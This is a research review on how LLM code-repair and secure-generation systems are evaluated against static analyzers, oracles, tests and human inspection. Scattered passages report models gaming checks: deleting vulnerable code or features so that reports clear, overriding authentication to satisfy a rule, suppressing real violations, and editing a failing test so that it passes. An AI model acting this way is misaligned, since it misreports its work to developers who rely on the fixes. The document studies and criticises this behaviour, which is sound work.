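Some runs never settled. In one, Gemini changed `l - k + 1` to `l - k` on the grounds that the length was wrong, then changed it back in the next round for the opposite reason. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise only one of the many correct ways to write a program. A whole-file rewrite lets it switch to that version in one step, while small edits can leave the program stuck between two versions.

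These damage rates probably don't apply to current repair assistants. Both models are small, and a real assistant usually has an analyzer report and often runs tests before it accepts an edit. But stronger models still make many unnecessary edits. When models were given Wynter's correct pull requests and not shown the checker's findings, Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 64% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 edited it in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%.

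Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. They applied the developers' own fixes to 200 SWE-bench tasks, then gave agents the original bug reports as if the bugs were still there. The right response was to leave the program alone, though agents could edit tests or documentation without penalty. Across five recent models, the agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases, even when the project's history showed the fix as the latest change. The test didn't measure how many of these changes broke anything.

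Instructions greatly affected how often GPT-5.4 mini left correct code alone. It did so in 60.5% of cases when given only the bug report, and in 47.5% when also told to reproduce the bug first. When the prompt added that the agent could abstain if there was nothing to fix, the share rose to 88.5%. But the same prompt led to worse results on 150 other tasks, where the code contained an incorrect fix and still needed work. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left that code alone in 93.6% of cases, up from 77.3%. The new prompt would have looked like a clear improvement in an evaluation that used only correct code.

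## Experiments that check fixes with something other than the analyzer

In a November 2026 study, Lunghi and colleagues scored the same programs twice, once with analyzers and once with oracles that don't depend on them. On the benchmark where the analyzers reported the most findings, the analyzer score rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share of programs that were both working and secure rose significantly in only two.

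The study is about code generation, not repair. A model writes a new program from a description, and an analyzer's reports guide it. The strategies differ in how the report reaches the model:

- Steering runs the analyzer Semgrep each time the model completes a line. If Semgrep reports a violation, the harness deletes that line and everything after it, adds the report and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The prompt tells the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.
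- Comment works in a similar way but puts the analyzer's message into the code as a comment.
- FDSP starts from a finished program. The model turns a report from the analyzer Bandit into several candidate fixes and applies them, until Bandit reports nothing or the rounds run out. Lunghi and colleagues also ran a version with Semgrep.
- PromSec also starts from a finished program and tries to lower Bandit's count, but the model never sees the report.
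- Self-Refine has the model criticise and rewrite its own code without any analyzer, so it serves as a control.

FDSP is effectively a repair loop, so its results apply most directly to repair assistants. Steering is relevant because it shows how a model reacts to a violation report, but it rewrites the rest of the program instead of editing code that people already use. None of the strategies ran tests while working, so a repair assistant that does would catch some of the damage described below. But a bad edit can do more harm in an existing project, where other code depends on the edited file.

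### Three benchmarks with different oracles

Lunghi and colleagues tested three open-weight models: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. They compared each strategy with a baseline in which the same model wrote the program without guidance. All the tasks were in Python.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Does the program work? | Is it secure? | Violations in the baseline programs |
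|---|---:|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Unit tests | Security tests | Rare |
| BaxBench | 84 | Tests of a running server | Live exploits | Common, but the most frequent one contradicts the task |
| RiskyPy | 73 | LLM judge | LLM judge | Very common |

Security tests and exploits run the program on hostile input. As *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) explains for a similar benchmark, a program fails only if it behaves insecurely on that input, not because its code resembles a dangerous pattern.

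*RiskyPy* is the most favourable setting for an analyzer. Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) included a task only if a small model could write a working solution and Bandit or Semgrep reported a violation in a second model's solution. Scoring security with the same analyzers would have been circular, so they used an LLM judge instead.

### Many more clean programs, few more secure ones

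The table gives the change from the baseline on RiskyPy, in percentage points of all tasks. "Clean" means the program works and neither analyzer reports a violation. "Secure" means the judge found that the program works and is secure. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Strategy | Clean, Qwen 14B | Clean, Qwen 72B | Clean, DeepSeek | Secure, Qwen 14B | Secure, Qwen 72B | Secure, DeepSeek |
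|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FDSP | +27.4* | +27.9* | +43.8* | −4.1 | −4.1 | +13.7* |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8* | +29.7* | +48.4* | −4.1 | −4.6 | +9.1 |
| Comment | +24.7* | +28.8* | +12.3* | 0.0 | +0.5 | −6.8 |
| Steering | +21.9* | +25.1* | +47.0* | −2.7 | −4.1 | +11.9* |
| Self-Refine (no analyzer) | 0.0 | −0.5 | +16.4* | 0.0 | −9.1 | +11.0* |

Across the 12 comparisons in the first four rows, both significant gains in security came from DeepSeek, and the share of secure programs fell in seven. These falls may be due to chance, since a change of 4.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model is only three tasks, and a benchmark this small could easily miss a modest real gain. But sample size can't explain why the clean share rose by more than 20 points for both Qwen models under all four strategies while the secure share hardly changed.

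DeepSeek's results show how this could mislead someone choosing between strategies. Steering is far ahead of Self-Refine on the clean measure, at 47.0 points against 16.4. The two are nearly equal on security, so much of the benefit may have come from running the model on its code a second time. With Comment, the two measures moved in opposite directions.

Under the security measure, a program with two weaknesses still counts as insecure after the model repairs one of them, so some correct repairs earn no credit.

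### How the violations related to real weaknesses

Many of the programs in which the analyzers reported violations were secure already. For DeepSeek's working baseline programs on RiskyPy, the published percentages give these counts over three runs:

| | Judged insecure | Judged secure | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least one violation | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| No violation | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Total | 96 | 115 | 211 |

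If a model rewrote the 99 secure programs in the top row until the analyzers reported nothing, and broke none of them, the clean share would rise by 45 points and the secure share wouldn't change. Across the three models, the judge rated 39% to 52% of the working programs with violations as secure. Violations were also a weak predictor of insecurity. 48% of DeepSeek's programs with violations were insecure, compared with 45% of all its working programs.

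On SecEvalPlus the analyzers had the opposite problem and missed most of the insecure programs. Between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test, but the analyzers reported violations in only 4.2% to 5.6% of those. For DeepSeek they flagged 9 of 215 insecure programs, so an assistant that repaired every reported violation would have left the other 206 insecure. *SPLASH* (2026) gives a likely reason. Analyzers are good at spotting dangerous code that is present, such as a database query built from user input, but a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match.

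Recall therefore ranged from about 4% to 94% for the same two analyzers, depending mostly on how the benchmark's makers chose the tasks. Recall on a human-labelled set falls in between. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had reviewers check 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, each for the one weakness its task was designed to provoke. Semgrep had 54% recall and 52% precision, and CodeQL had 34% recall and 67% precision. Semgrep and the reviewers agreed on only 65% of the individual programs, but they classed similar shares as secure (60% and 61%) because Semgrep's false alarms and misses happened to cancel out.

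### Programs that stop working

A repair can remove a violation simply by breaking the program. With Semgrep-guided FDSP, the share of the 14-billion-parameter model's RiskyPy programs with a Semgrep violation fell from 74.0% to 1.4%, but only 46.6% of the programs both worked and had no violations. Another 52.0% had no violations but didn't work, which Semgrep doesn't check.

Chenail-Larcher and colleagues ran a simpler repair loop, in which a model rewrote its program whenever Bandit reported a violation:

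| | Qwen3-4B, before → after | Seed-Coder-8B, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| No Bandit violation | 9.9% → 52.5% | 5.0% → 59.4% |
| No Semgrep violation | 32.7% → 79.2% | 34.6% → 83.2% |
| Works | 57.4% → 29.7% | 72.3% → 37.6% |
| Works, no Bandit violation | 3.0% → 17.8% | 2.0% → 25.7% |

Semgrep played no part in the repairs and still showed a large gain, so the models weren't merely exploiting a quirk of Bandit. But Semgrep didn't detect that about half of the working programs had stopped working. Lunghi and colleagues also point out that Bandit and Semgrep share rules for the most common patterns in these benchmarks, which makes Semgrep a weaker check than it seems.

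Sometimes the model leaves out the risky code. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) inspected cases where a security method had turned a working but insecure program into a broken one with no violations. The four methods had removed the vulnerable code in 60% to 92% of these cases, with PromSec the worst. One program contained only its imports and a function declaration. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) shows how this inflates a security score. CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's output secure, but only 15.5% was both secure and working.

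Empty edits have the same effect on real projects. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 212 small changes to open-source C projects. Qwen3-Coder produced 44 empty or incomplete patches. The Clang analyzer reported 53 issues in the model's patches and 61 in the developers' own, so the count alone makes the model look slightly more careful.

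### Obeying a false positive

A program can also lose behaviour that its users need. Each BaxBench program is a web server that runs in a container, and the tests connect to it from outside. The specification therefore requires it to accept connections on every network interface, which the address `0.0.0.0` does. Semgrep has a rule against exactly that:

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)    # required by the task, reported by Semgrep

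app.run(host="127.0.0.1", port=5000)  # no violation, but unreachable from outside
```

The rule makes sense for a developer's laptop, where an open server may expose private data, but here the task requires the address, so the report is a false positive. Steering's prompt told the models to put the task first, yet they removed the address in 79 of the 83 cases where the baseline program had worked. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance. A model that acts on a false positive may break code that a developer could have left intact by ignoring the report.

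This edit can also distort an independent oracle's results. An exploit can't reach a server that accepts no outside connections, so the attack fails and the program looks secure. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's servers that an exploit could compromise fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that was both working and secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. FDSP with Bandit reduced DeepSeek's attack rate to zero, but only 2.4% of the servers still worked. Security tests therefore have to count a program as a success only if it also works.

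Models don't follow every report. One Semgrep rule warns about requests to web addresses computed at runtime, but many RiskyPy tasks require such requests. DeepSeek kept the reported behaviour in 53% of those cases. Because instructing the model to ignore conflicting reports was so unreliable, Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing them from the model's input. They also suggest requiring the model either to fix a violation or to justify the code against the specification, much as MISRA requires a documented deviation. However, *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that coding agents can filter out most false positives but may discard real vulnerabilities with them.

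### Reports that clear while the weakness stays

Sham removals are the hardest to notice because the program still works. On RiskyPy they made up at most about 12% of the cases where Steering acted on a rule.

A vulnerability in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives, shows how a fix can stop the reported attack but not a variant of it. An archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, which the library would write outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the project added a check that the file's full path begins with the folder's path. But `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which is in a different folder, also begins with `/tmp/x/target`. The check remained unchanged for more than nine years before the developers added the missing slash after the folder's path.

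*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what it calls the oracle-reuse problem, in which the same evidence is used to guide a repair and then to judge it. One LLM agent patched a known vulnerability and another attacked the result. In 41% of runs, the attacker found a different exploit that worked after the patch had blocked the first one. The experiment used 101 real vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. The agents started from traces like those an analyzer produces, so the result is directly relevant to repair assistants.

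The final score came from exploits that neither agent had seen. A single repair attempt by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, blocked 78.1% of the attacks that the official fix stopped, and the adversarial system blocked 84.7%. An evaluator who replayed only the first exploit would have missed the attacks that still got through.

### One rule that went well and one that went badly

To see what became of each violation, Lunghi and colleagues paired every program with each rule that had interrupted its generation, then compared the result with the baseline program for the same task. They sorted the pairs into five outcomes, giving each pair the first label that fits:

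1. Did nothing: the analyzer still reports the violation, or the baseline program was already secure.
2. Broke: the baseline program worked and the new one doesn't.
3. Already broken: the baseline program didn't work either.
4. Silenced: the violation has gone and the program works, but it is still insecure.
5. Solved: the violation has gone and the program is working and secure.

DeepSeek did very well on the rule against Python's `eval` function, while Qwen 72B did badly. Every model did badly on the rule about network addresses.

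| Outcome | `eval`, DeepSeek | `eval`, Qwen 72B | Network address, DeepSeek |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Solved | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Silenced | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Broke | 0 | 23 | 18 |
| Did nothing | 6 | 32 | 56 |
| Already broken | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Total pairs | 33 | 63 | 78 |

The largest category, "did nothing", has a misleading name. It includes pairs in which the baseline program was secure and Steering broke it, because "did nothing" comes before "broke" in the labeling order. Damage from false positives is therefore counted under "did nothing". Across the three models, 79 servers lost their required address, but only 38 pairs under that rule are labeled "broke", so at least 41 of these servers are in other categories.

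The same thing probably happened on RiskyPy. DeepSeek had 211 working programs without guidance and about 180 with Steering, a net loss of 31, but the published rates imply at most 14 pairs labelled "broke". The "broke" rates can seriously understate the damage to code that needed no repair. Lunghi and colleagues describe them as upper bounds, since one bad fix gives every rule in its program that label, but for that to be right they would have had to check for broken programs first.

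### How far to trust these results

The RiskyPy scores depend on an LLM judge, and even people find it hard to judge security consistently. Two experienced engineers labelled 50 of the programs and agreed on 33. One considered 30 of the 50 secure, and the other 17. The judge agreed with each engineer slightly more often than they agreed with each other, and it matched them on 28 of the 33 programs on which they agreed. A judge as strict as the second engineer would probably have classed fewer of the programs with violations as secure, so the range of 39% to 52% could shift considerably.

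Other evidence on LLM judges is mixed. Dai and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that one LLM had reported a vulnerability in every program and was wrong about half of them, while CodeQL missed 19 of 21 real vulnerabilities. But *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) found that its LLM judge clearly outperformed two analyzers on 142 human-labeled programs.

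The contrast between the two scores is more reliable than their levels, because the same judge scored every strategy. Results on BaxBench, which tested security with exploits, also support the contrast. There, Semgrep-guided FDSP removed every Semgrep violation from DeepSeek's programs, but the share of working, clean programs barely changed and the share of working, secure programs fell by 14.3 percentage points.

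The results for individual rules are much less certain. Of Semgrep's 225 rules, only 11 interrupted Steering, and only six did so ten or more times with any one model. The larger models ran each task three times, so DeepSeek's 33 pairs for `eval` may come from as few as 11 tasks. The study also covers only single Python files and two fast analyzers that mostly match patterns. An analyzer that traces data through a whole program might give fewer false positives, but it would be too slow to run after every line.

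### A repair system that failed few tests

*LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors* (Karimipour, Joos and colleagues, 2025) found far less damage from Java repairs. The study used NullAway, a checker from Uber that reports where a program might crash because a value is missing, or `null`. After an automatic tool added annotations to 12 projects, 1,119 violations still needed other changes.

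Their system, NullRepair, follows a flowchart based on 200 violations that the researchers had resolved by hand. It first tries a few rewrites that are almost always safe. It then uses the model to judge whether the violation is a false positive and, if so, adds a cast that suppresses the report. For the remaining violations, it adds annotations or shows the model how the project handles the same value elsewhere. The study compared NullRepair with the general coding agent mini-SWE-agent and with a single prompt per violation. All three used GPT-5.1.

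| | NullRepair | mini-SWE-agent | Single prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations resolved | 63% | 78% | 72% |
| Failed tests, out of 15,003 | 35 (0.23%) | 1,233 (8.2%) | 2,822 (18.8%) |
| Projects with no failed tests | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Patches rated likely acceptable | 29 of 75 | 18 of 75 | 16 of 75 |
| Patches rated likely unacceptable | 30 of 75 | 39 of 75 | 45 of 75 |

On the nine projects that the researchers hadn't used to design the flowchart, NullRepair's test failure rate was 0.26%. The analyzer count ranks NullRepair last and the tests rank it first. One case shows why. A method called `getChannel` returned `null` when it couldn't find a channel, and NullAway reported a violation. Both competitors replaced the return with an exception:

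```java
return null;                                             // before
throw new IllegalStateException("Channel not found");    // after
```

The violation disappears, but another method calls `getChannel` to check that a channel doesn't exist before creating it. That method now crashes whenever it tries to create one. NullRepair ran out of attempts and proposed nothing, so the program kept working, but the violation counted as unfixed.

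The researchers produced the ratings in the table themselves, without knowing which system had written which patch. They looked only at violations that all three systems had cleared. Their comments imply that 42 of the 75 violations were false positives, and NullRepair identified 33 of those. They preferred NullRepair's patch to both others in 28 cases, and in 21 of these it had identified a false positive and suppressed it. Much of NullRepair's advantage therefore came from its ability to leave the code alone, which Steering's prompt allowed but the models rarely did with the network address.

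### Why the damage varies

NullRepair's 0.26% failure rate is a share of tests, so it can't be compared directly with the 14-point fall in working RiskyPy programs under Steering. A single bad edit can fail hundreds of tests. In the jadx project, mini-SWE-agent's edits failed 628 of 751 tests, half of all its failures. Many bad edits can also fail no tests. Two projects, libgdx and wala-util, had 47% of the violations but only 99 of the 15,003 tests, and none of the three systems failed any of those 99. The low failure rate is therefore weak evidence about nearly half of NullRepair's edits. This also helps explain why reviewers rejected 40% of a sample of its patches when so few tests failed.

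The kind of rule makes a large difference. Lunghi and colleagues subtracted the share of pairs that Steering broke from the share it solved:

| What the rule requires | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B | DeepSeek |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Replace the XML parser with a safer one | −6.1 | +3.0 | +28.3 |
| Stop using `eval` | −31.6 | −33.3 | +63.6 |
| Stop passing commands through a shell | −27.8 | −4.2 | −2.2 |
| Stop listening on every network interface | −25.9 | −15.9 | −23.1 |

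Replacing the parser is a local change. Removing `eval` usually means restructuring the code around it, which DeepSeek could often do and the Qwen models could not. The last rule has no correct fix when the task requires the address. Semgrep's severity levels didn't predict these differences. The parser and shell rules both have the higher level but had very different results.

A stronger model helps, but size alone doesn't seem to determine the results. Qwen 72B has about five times as many parameters as Qwen 14B but did little better on RiskyPy. DeepSeek is newer, larger and from another company, so we can't tell from the study which of these accounts for its lead. How a system uses its model can matter just as much. In the study by Karimipour and colleagues, the same model failed between 0.2% and 18.8% of the tests, depending on the system.

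Tests can overstate the damage a fix does. Sorald's 24% failure rate came mostly from tests that created objects its edits had deliberately ruled out. But tests probably understate damage more often. For example, a server that accepts connections only from its own machine will pass every test that runs on that machine. Chong and colleagues read GPT-4o's patches for the video software FFmpeg and judged only 10 of 75 correct, though all 56 that they could test passed the project's test suite. At least 46 patches therefore passed without doing what the developers' change did, because many of the original changes had come without a test for the bug.

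## People and models judging samples of warnings and fixes

A reader can notice that a patch does the wrong thing or that the code needed no patch. Reading an edit takes longer than running tests, so evaluators judge only a sample. Joos and colleagues judged a sample of edits from their agent CodeCureAgent, and their counts show what the automatic checks missed.

### An agent that may suppress

From their 95,083 SonarQube violations, Joos and colleagues drew one at random for each of the 291 rules that occurred, then another 709 at random. The resulting 1,000 violations came from 106 Java projects. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini and handled one violation at a time, in two stages:

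1. A classifier reads the rule's documentation and searches the code. It then considers whether the analyzer applied the rule correctly, whether the developer may have broken it on purpose, and whether a fix is possible without breaking anything. On that basis it calls the violation real or false.
2. A repair stage edits the code if the violation is real. If it is false, the stage adds a suppression, usually `//NOSONAR`.

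"False" therefore includes deliberate violations. In the project Amidst, the method `compareNewerIsGreater(version1, version2)` calls `compareNewerIsLower(version2, version1)`. SonarQube reported that the arguments were in the wrong order, but the agent suppressed the report because the method reverses them deliberately.

The agent classified 304 violations (30.4%) as false positives. It produced 968 plausible fixes, meaning fixes that passed the build, the analyzer and the tests, and 303 of these were suppressions. One member of the research team then judged a sample of 291 violations, one per rule, and discussed unclear cases with the others.

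| | Agent called it real | Agent called it false | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations | 696 | 304 | 1,000 |
| Plausible fix | 665 (95.6%) | 303 (99.7%) | 968 (96.8%) |
| Violations inspected | 191 | 100 | 291 |
| Verdict right | 186 (97.4%) | 81 (81.0%) | 267 (91.8%) |
| Verdict and edit both right | 170 (89.0%) | 81 (81.0%) | 251 (86.3%) |

Suppressions scored higher than code repairs on the automatic checks (99.7% vs. 95.6%) but lower on inspection (81% vs. 89%). A suppression comment can't break the build or fail a test, and its purpose is to clear the report. An assistant that suppressed every warning would probably score close to 100% on plausible fixes.

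In 19 of the 100 inspected suppression cases, the violation was real. Under a raw removal count, at least 18 of these would have scored as violations removed with nothing introduced, the best result an edit can get. Over the whole inspected set, the count would have been at least 277 removals out of 291 (95%), when only 251 were right.

A wrong suppression is worse than doing nothing, because an untouched violation stays on the list for the next developer to find. The agent wrongly suppressed about 9% of the real violations in the sample (19 of 205). Joos and colleagues regard these errors as fairly mild, because the program behaves as it did before.

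The inspection also gives a better estimate of the share of false violations than the 30.4%, which is only the agent's own verdict. If the error rates in the sample hold for all 1,000 violations, about 246 of the 304 that the agent called "false" were false, as were about 18 of the 696 it called "real". About 26% of the violations were therefore false, so alert precision was about 74%. The bounds on recall were so wide because this precision was unknown.

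These figures are rough because the inspected sample contains one violation per rule. A rule that SonarQube reported once in 132 projects counts as much as one reported thousands of times, so 86.3% is closer to an average across rules than to the share of a typical backlog that the agent would handle correctly. Adjusting for the larger share of suppressions in the sample raises the figure only to about 87%. The sample can't show whether the agent does better or worse on common rules.

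### What the automatic checks caught

Joos and colleagues also switched off the checks one at a time. They counted an edit as a false accept if the remaining checks accepted it but the full set would have rejected it.

| Checks in force | Edits that would pass all three checks | False accepts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Build, analyzer and tests | 968 | 0 |
| Build and analyzer | 961 | 9 |
| Build only | 861 | 123 |
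| None | 751 | 249 |

Only nine bad edits got through without the tests, so the tests appear to add very little. But the table can't include errors that pass all three checks. The inspection found about 27 of those among 291 violations: eight incorrect repairs and 18 or 19 wrong suppressions. At that rate, the full 1,000 would contain about 90, ten times as many as the tests stopped.

The agent may also edit the tests. In a project that exports monitoring data, it followed a rule to use `%n`, the operating system's own line ending, instead of `\n`. A test that simulates Windows then failed because it split the output at `\n`. The agent changed the test to accept either ending, and Joos and colleagues present this as a success because they consider the test faulty. They may well be right, but if another program reads this output and expects `\n` on every system, the change to `%n` was a real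 regression. The altered test will pass in either case, but a reviewer who sees the whole edit can check for this problem.

### When an automatic score is good enough

In *PredicateFix*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) inspected some of their results and argued on that basis that the automatic score was reliable enough for the rest. Their system gives a model an example of safe code to imitate. It finds one by reversing a condition in the analyzer's rule and looking for clean code that the altered rule now reports, because that code is likely to contain what the vulnerable code lacks.

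The benchmark consists of 117 published vulnerabilities in which the developers' own patch had cleared a CodeQL alert. Every alert is therefore real, and the evaluation doesn't have to deal with false positives. Xiao and colleagues call a repair successful if the alert disappears, and correct if they also found on inspection that it hadn't removed or broken existing functions. With PredicateFix, the six models scored as follows:

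| Model | Successful | Correct | Share of successes that were correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 75 | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91 | 81 | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88 | 76 | 86% |
| Qwen2 | 85 | 73 | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84 | 66 | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 74 | 88% |

They also compared PredicateFix with five other ways of helping the model, such as showing it old patches or the rule's documentation. This produced up to 3,510 patches, too many to check for correctness, so they reported only the number of successes. They argue that this is adequate for a qualitative finding because about 85% of successes had proved correct.

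The argument holds for Xiao and colleagues' main conclusion. With every model, PredicateFix produced more correct repairs than a plain prompt produced successes, correct or not. The margin was smallest for GPT-4o, at 75 to 70. A rival technique would need more than 75 successes with that model to beat PredicateFix, even if all of them were correct. Xiao and colleagues describe the rivals' gains over the plain prompt as small and sometimes negative.

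Success counts don't reliably rank models that are close together. GPT-4o has the most successes but ranks third on correct repairs, and GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 tie on successes but differ by eight correct repairs. Across all the inspected results, 79% to 90% of successes were correct, so a relative lead of less than about 15% could reverse on inspection.

Nobody inspected the five rival techniques, so their share may lie outside that range. One of them shows the model the rule's source code, which might lead it to satisfy the rule without fixing the problem. In one example, GPT-4o, given the rule's source, overrode a program's whole authentication mechanism and left a placeholder comment.

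PredicateFix has a similar weakness because it tries new examples until the alert disappears, which gives bad patches more chances to pass. It added 167 successes across the six models, of which a net 137 (82%) were correct, compared with 86% of the plain prompt's successes.

An older study shows that the 85% is far from general. In *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?*, Wadhwa, Pradhan and colleagues (2023) built CORE, in which GPT-3.5 proposed ten revisions of each Python file and CodeQL discarded those that still broke the rule being checked. Fifteen developers then judged the 2,397 revisions that had passed, with one developer per revision, and rejected 1,321 (55%). Even so, 71% of the files had at least one revision that a developer accepted.

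GPT-3.5 was a much weaker model, but the standard was also stricter. The developers were instructed to reject an otherwise correct revision if it added a print statement or unnecessarily renamed a variable, while Xiao and colleagues rejected only patches that removed or broke functions. An inspection result from one study therefore can't validate the automatic score in another, even when both use the same analyzer.

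Joos and colleagues later ran CORE (with GPT-4.1 mini), the template tool Sorald and the LLM refactoring tool iSMELL on their own 1,000 violations. Sorald's templates covered 62 of the violations, 21 of which were in the inspected sample.

| | Plausible fixes, of 62 | Correct fixes, of 21 inspected |
|---|---:|---:|
| CodeCureAgent | 62 | 20 |
| iSMELL | 48 | 13 |
| CORE | 47 | 14 |
| Sorald | 43 | 16 |

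The three older tools rank in the opposite order when their fixes are inspected than when plausible fixes are counted. With only 21 cases, this could be chance, but it illustrates how little a small lead in plausible fixes means.

Much of CodeCureAgent's lead in plausible fixes comes from suppressing warnings, which the other tools don't attempt. Its plausible-fix rate is 29 points higher than CORE's over all 1,000 violations and 20 points higher over those CodeCureAgent called real. The published rates also imply that CORE's code edits passed all the checks for about 150 of the 304 violations that CodeCureAgent called false. Since most of those verdicts were right, many of the 150 edits probably changed code that didn't need changing.

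### How many fixes to read

An evaluator can estimate fix precision by drawing removals at random and asking a reviewer whether each violation was real and each edit right. The draw has to include suppressions and deletions. If 170 of 200 removals are right, fix precision is about 85%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 percentage points either way. A sample of 50 would give a margin of about 10 points, and 800 would give 2.5.

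This margin is too narrow if the removals cluster by repository, as AMD's hunks do. If the sample has ten removals from each of 20 repositories and the correlation within a repository is 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 200 removals carry about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the margin widens to about 8 points.

Accounting for clustering can also make a significant difference insignificant. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested versions of an AI code-review pipeline on eight programs with planted defects, running each version three times per program. One version found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. A test that treats the runs as independent gives p = 0.017. But a version usually found a defect in all three runs or in none, so the sample was effectively eight programs. A test that treats each program as one unit gives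 p = 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports from interviews at Tencent that a reviewer needs about ten minutes to examine one alarm. At that speed, reviewing 200 removals would take about 33 hours, plus the time to read the edits. If that is too long, it makes sense to sample suppressions more heavily than code repairs, because the automatic checks are least able to assess suppressions, and to weight the results afterwards.

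A second sample, drawn from the original violations, would measure alert precision and make it possible to estimate recall. AMD's local model removed 493 of every 1,000 violations. Suppose 85% of those removals were proper repairs of real violations, and 70% of the original violations were real. Then the model repaired about 419 of 700 real violations, or 60%. From the counts alone, that share could have been anywhere from 28% to 70%.

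All of this depends on the reviewer being right. People often disagree about whether code is secure, so for security fixes it is worth the extra hours to have a second reviewer check at least part of the sample.

### Precision that rises by deletion

An assistant can also raise its fix precision by withholding its less certain edits. Kwon points out that this works if the withheld edits are more likely to be wrong than the others, and that the report doesn't show how many of them were right. Kwon traces the trade-off to a 1970 paper by Chow, and later work by El-Yaniv and Wiener named it risk-coverage, where coverage is the share of cases the system answers.

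In CORE's second stage, GPT-4 graded each revision that had passed CodeQL, using the same instructions as the developers who reviewed them. The developers judged every revision, including those that GPT-4 marked down, so Wadhwa and colleagues could count how many good revisions a filter based on GPT-4's grades would have discarded.

| | All revisions that passed CodeQL | Only those GPT-4 strongly accepted |
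|---|---:|---:|
| Revisions shown | 2,397 | 1,756 |
| Accepted by a developer | 1,076 (45%) | 921 (52%) |
| Files with a revision to show | 453 | 410 |
| Files with an accepted revision | 320 (71% of 453) | 298 (73% of 410) |
| The same, as a share of all 520 files | 62% | 57% |

Both precision figures rise with the filter, but 22 fewer files get a usable fix. The 71% and 73% exclude files for which the system had nothing to show, and the filter increases the number of those files. The filter may still be worthwhile, since it removes 486 bad revisions along with 155 good ones, but a team needs both counts to decide.

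Multiplying precision by coverage prevents this kind of misleading improvement. For CORE's files, 0.73 × 410/520 gives the 57% in the last row. For a repair assistant, the equivalent is the number of correct repairs divided by the number of violations the analyzer reported, including those the assistant skipped.

Kwon treats a review run as incomplete until someone has audited what it dropped. For an assistant like CodeCureAgent, that means auditing the suppressions, because they are technically edits but hide the violation from everyone.

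### Models as judges of violations

If a model could label violations reliably, an evaluator wouldn't need to sample. Du and colleagues tested whether models could do this on 433 alarms from Tencent's advertising software, 105 of them real bugs and 328 false alarms. Tencent's developers had labelled the alarms in their normal work, and a second reviewer had checked those they marked false.

Four models with a basic prompt, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, classified 40% to 55% of the alarms correctly. Calling every alarm false would have been right 76% of the time. The best method uses static analysis to extract the conditions that must hold along the path to the bug, then asks the model whether they can all be true together. It classified 93% to 94% of the alarms correctly and dismissed 94% to 98% of the false ones. But its recall was 0.75 to 0.88, so it also dismissed 13 to 26 of the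 105 real bugs.

The alarms were probably easier than average, because Du and colleagues excluded those that reviewers couldn't resolve or whose surrounding code was missing. The methods performed worst on long functions with many conditions.

In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) report far better results on three test suites. They ran mid-tier reasoning models such as o4-mini several times on each alert and checked whether the verdicts agreed. On one suite they also had the model weigh the reasoning from each run. The models recognised at least 98% of the real bugs and at least 94.8% of the false alarms.

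Some of these results may reflect memorisation. On Juliet, a widely used public suite, o4-mini could often identify the original test cases even after Klieber and colleagues had disguised them. They therefore base their general claims mainly on another suite, FormAI, which they labelled themselves. Because those labels are unpublished, models can't have memorised them, but outsiders can't check them.

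On real kernel code, newer models did much worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* compared ways of filtering its 200 Android driver warnings, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. In Codex, a general coding agent, and BugLens, which was built for this task, the model decides which warnings to keep. In the paper's own system, EVIDENT, the model only writes a small C program that sets up the relevant code. The analyzer Frama-C/Eva then determines whether the reported error can occur in that program.

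| System | Model | False alarms dismissed, of 160 | Confirmed bugs dismissed, of 40 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing bugs | GPT-5.5 | 123 | 11 |
| BugLens | GPT-5.5 | 127 | 14 |
| BugLens | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 127 | 14 |
| BugLens | GLM-5.1 | 132 | 17 |
| BugLens | GPT-5.4 mini | 28 | 4 |
| EVIDENT | GPT-5.5 | 102 | 0 |
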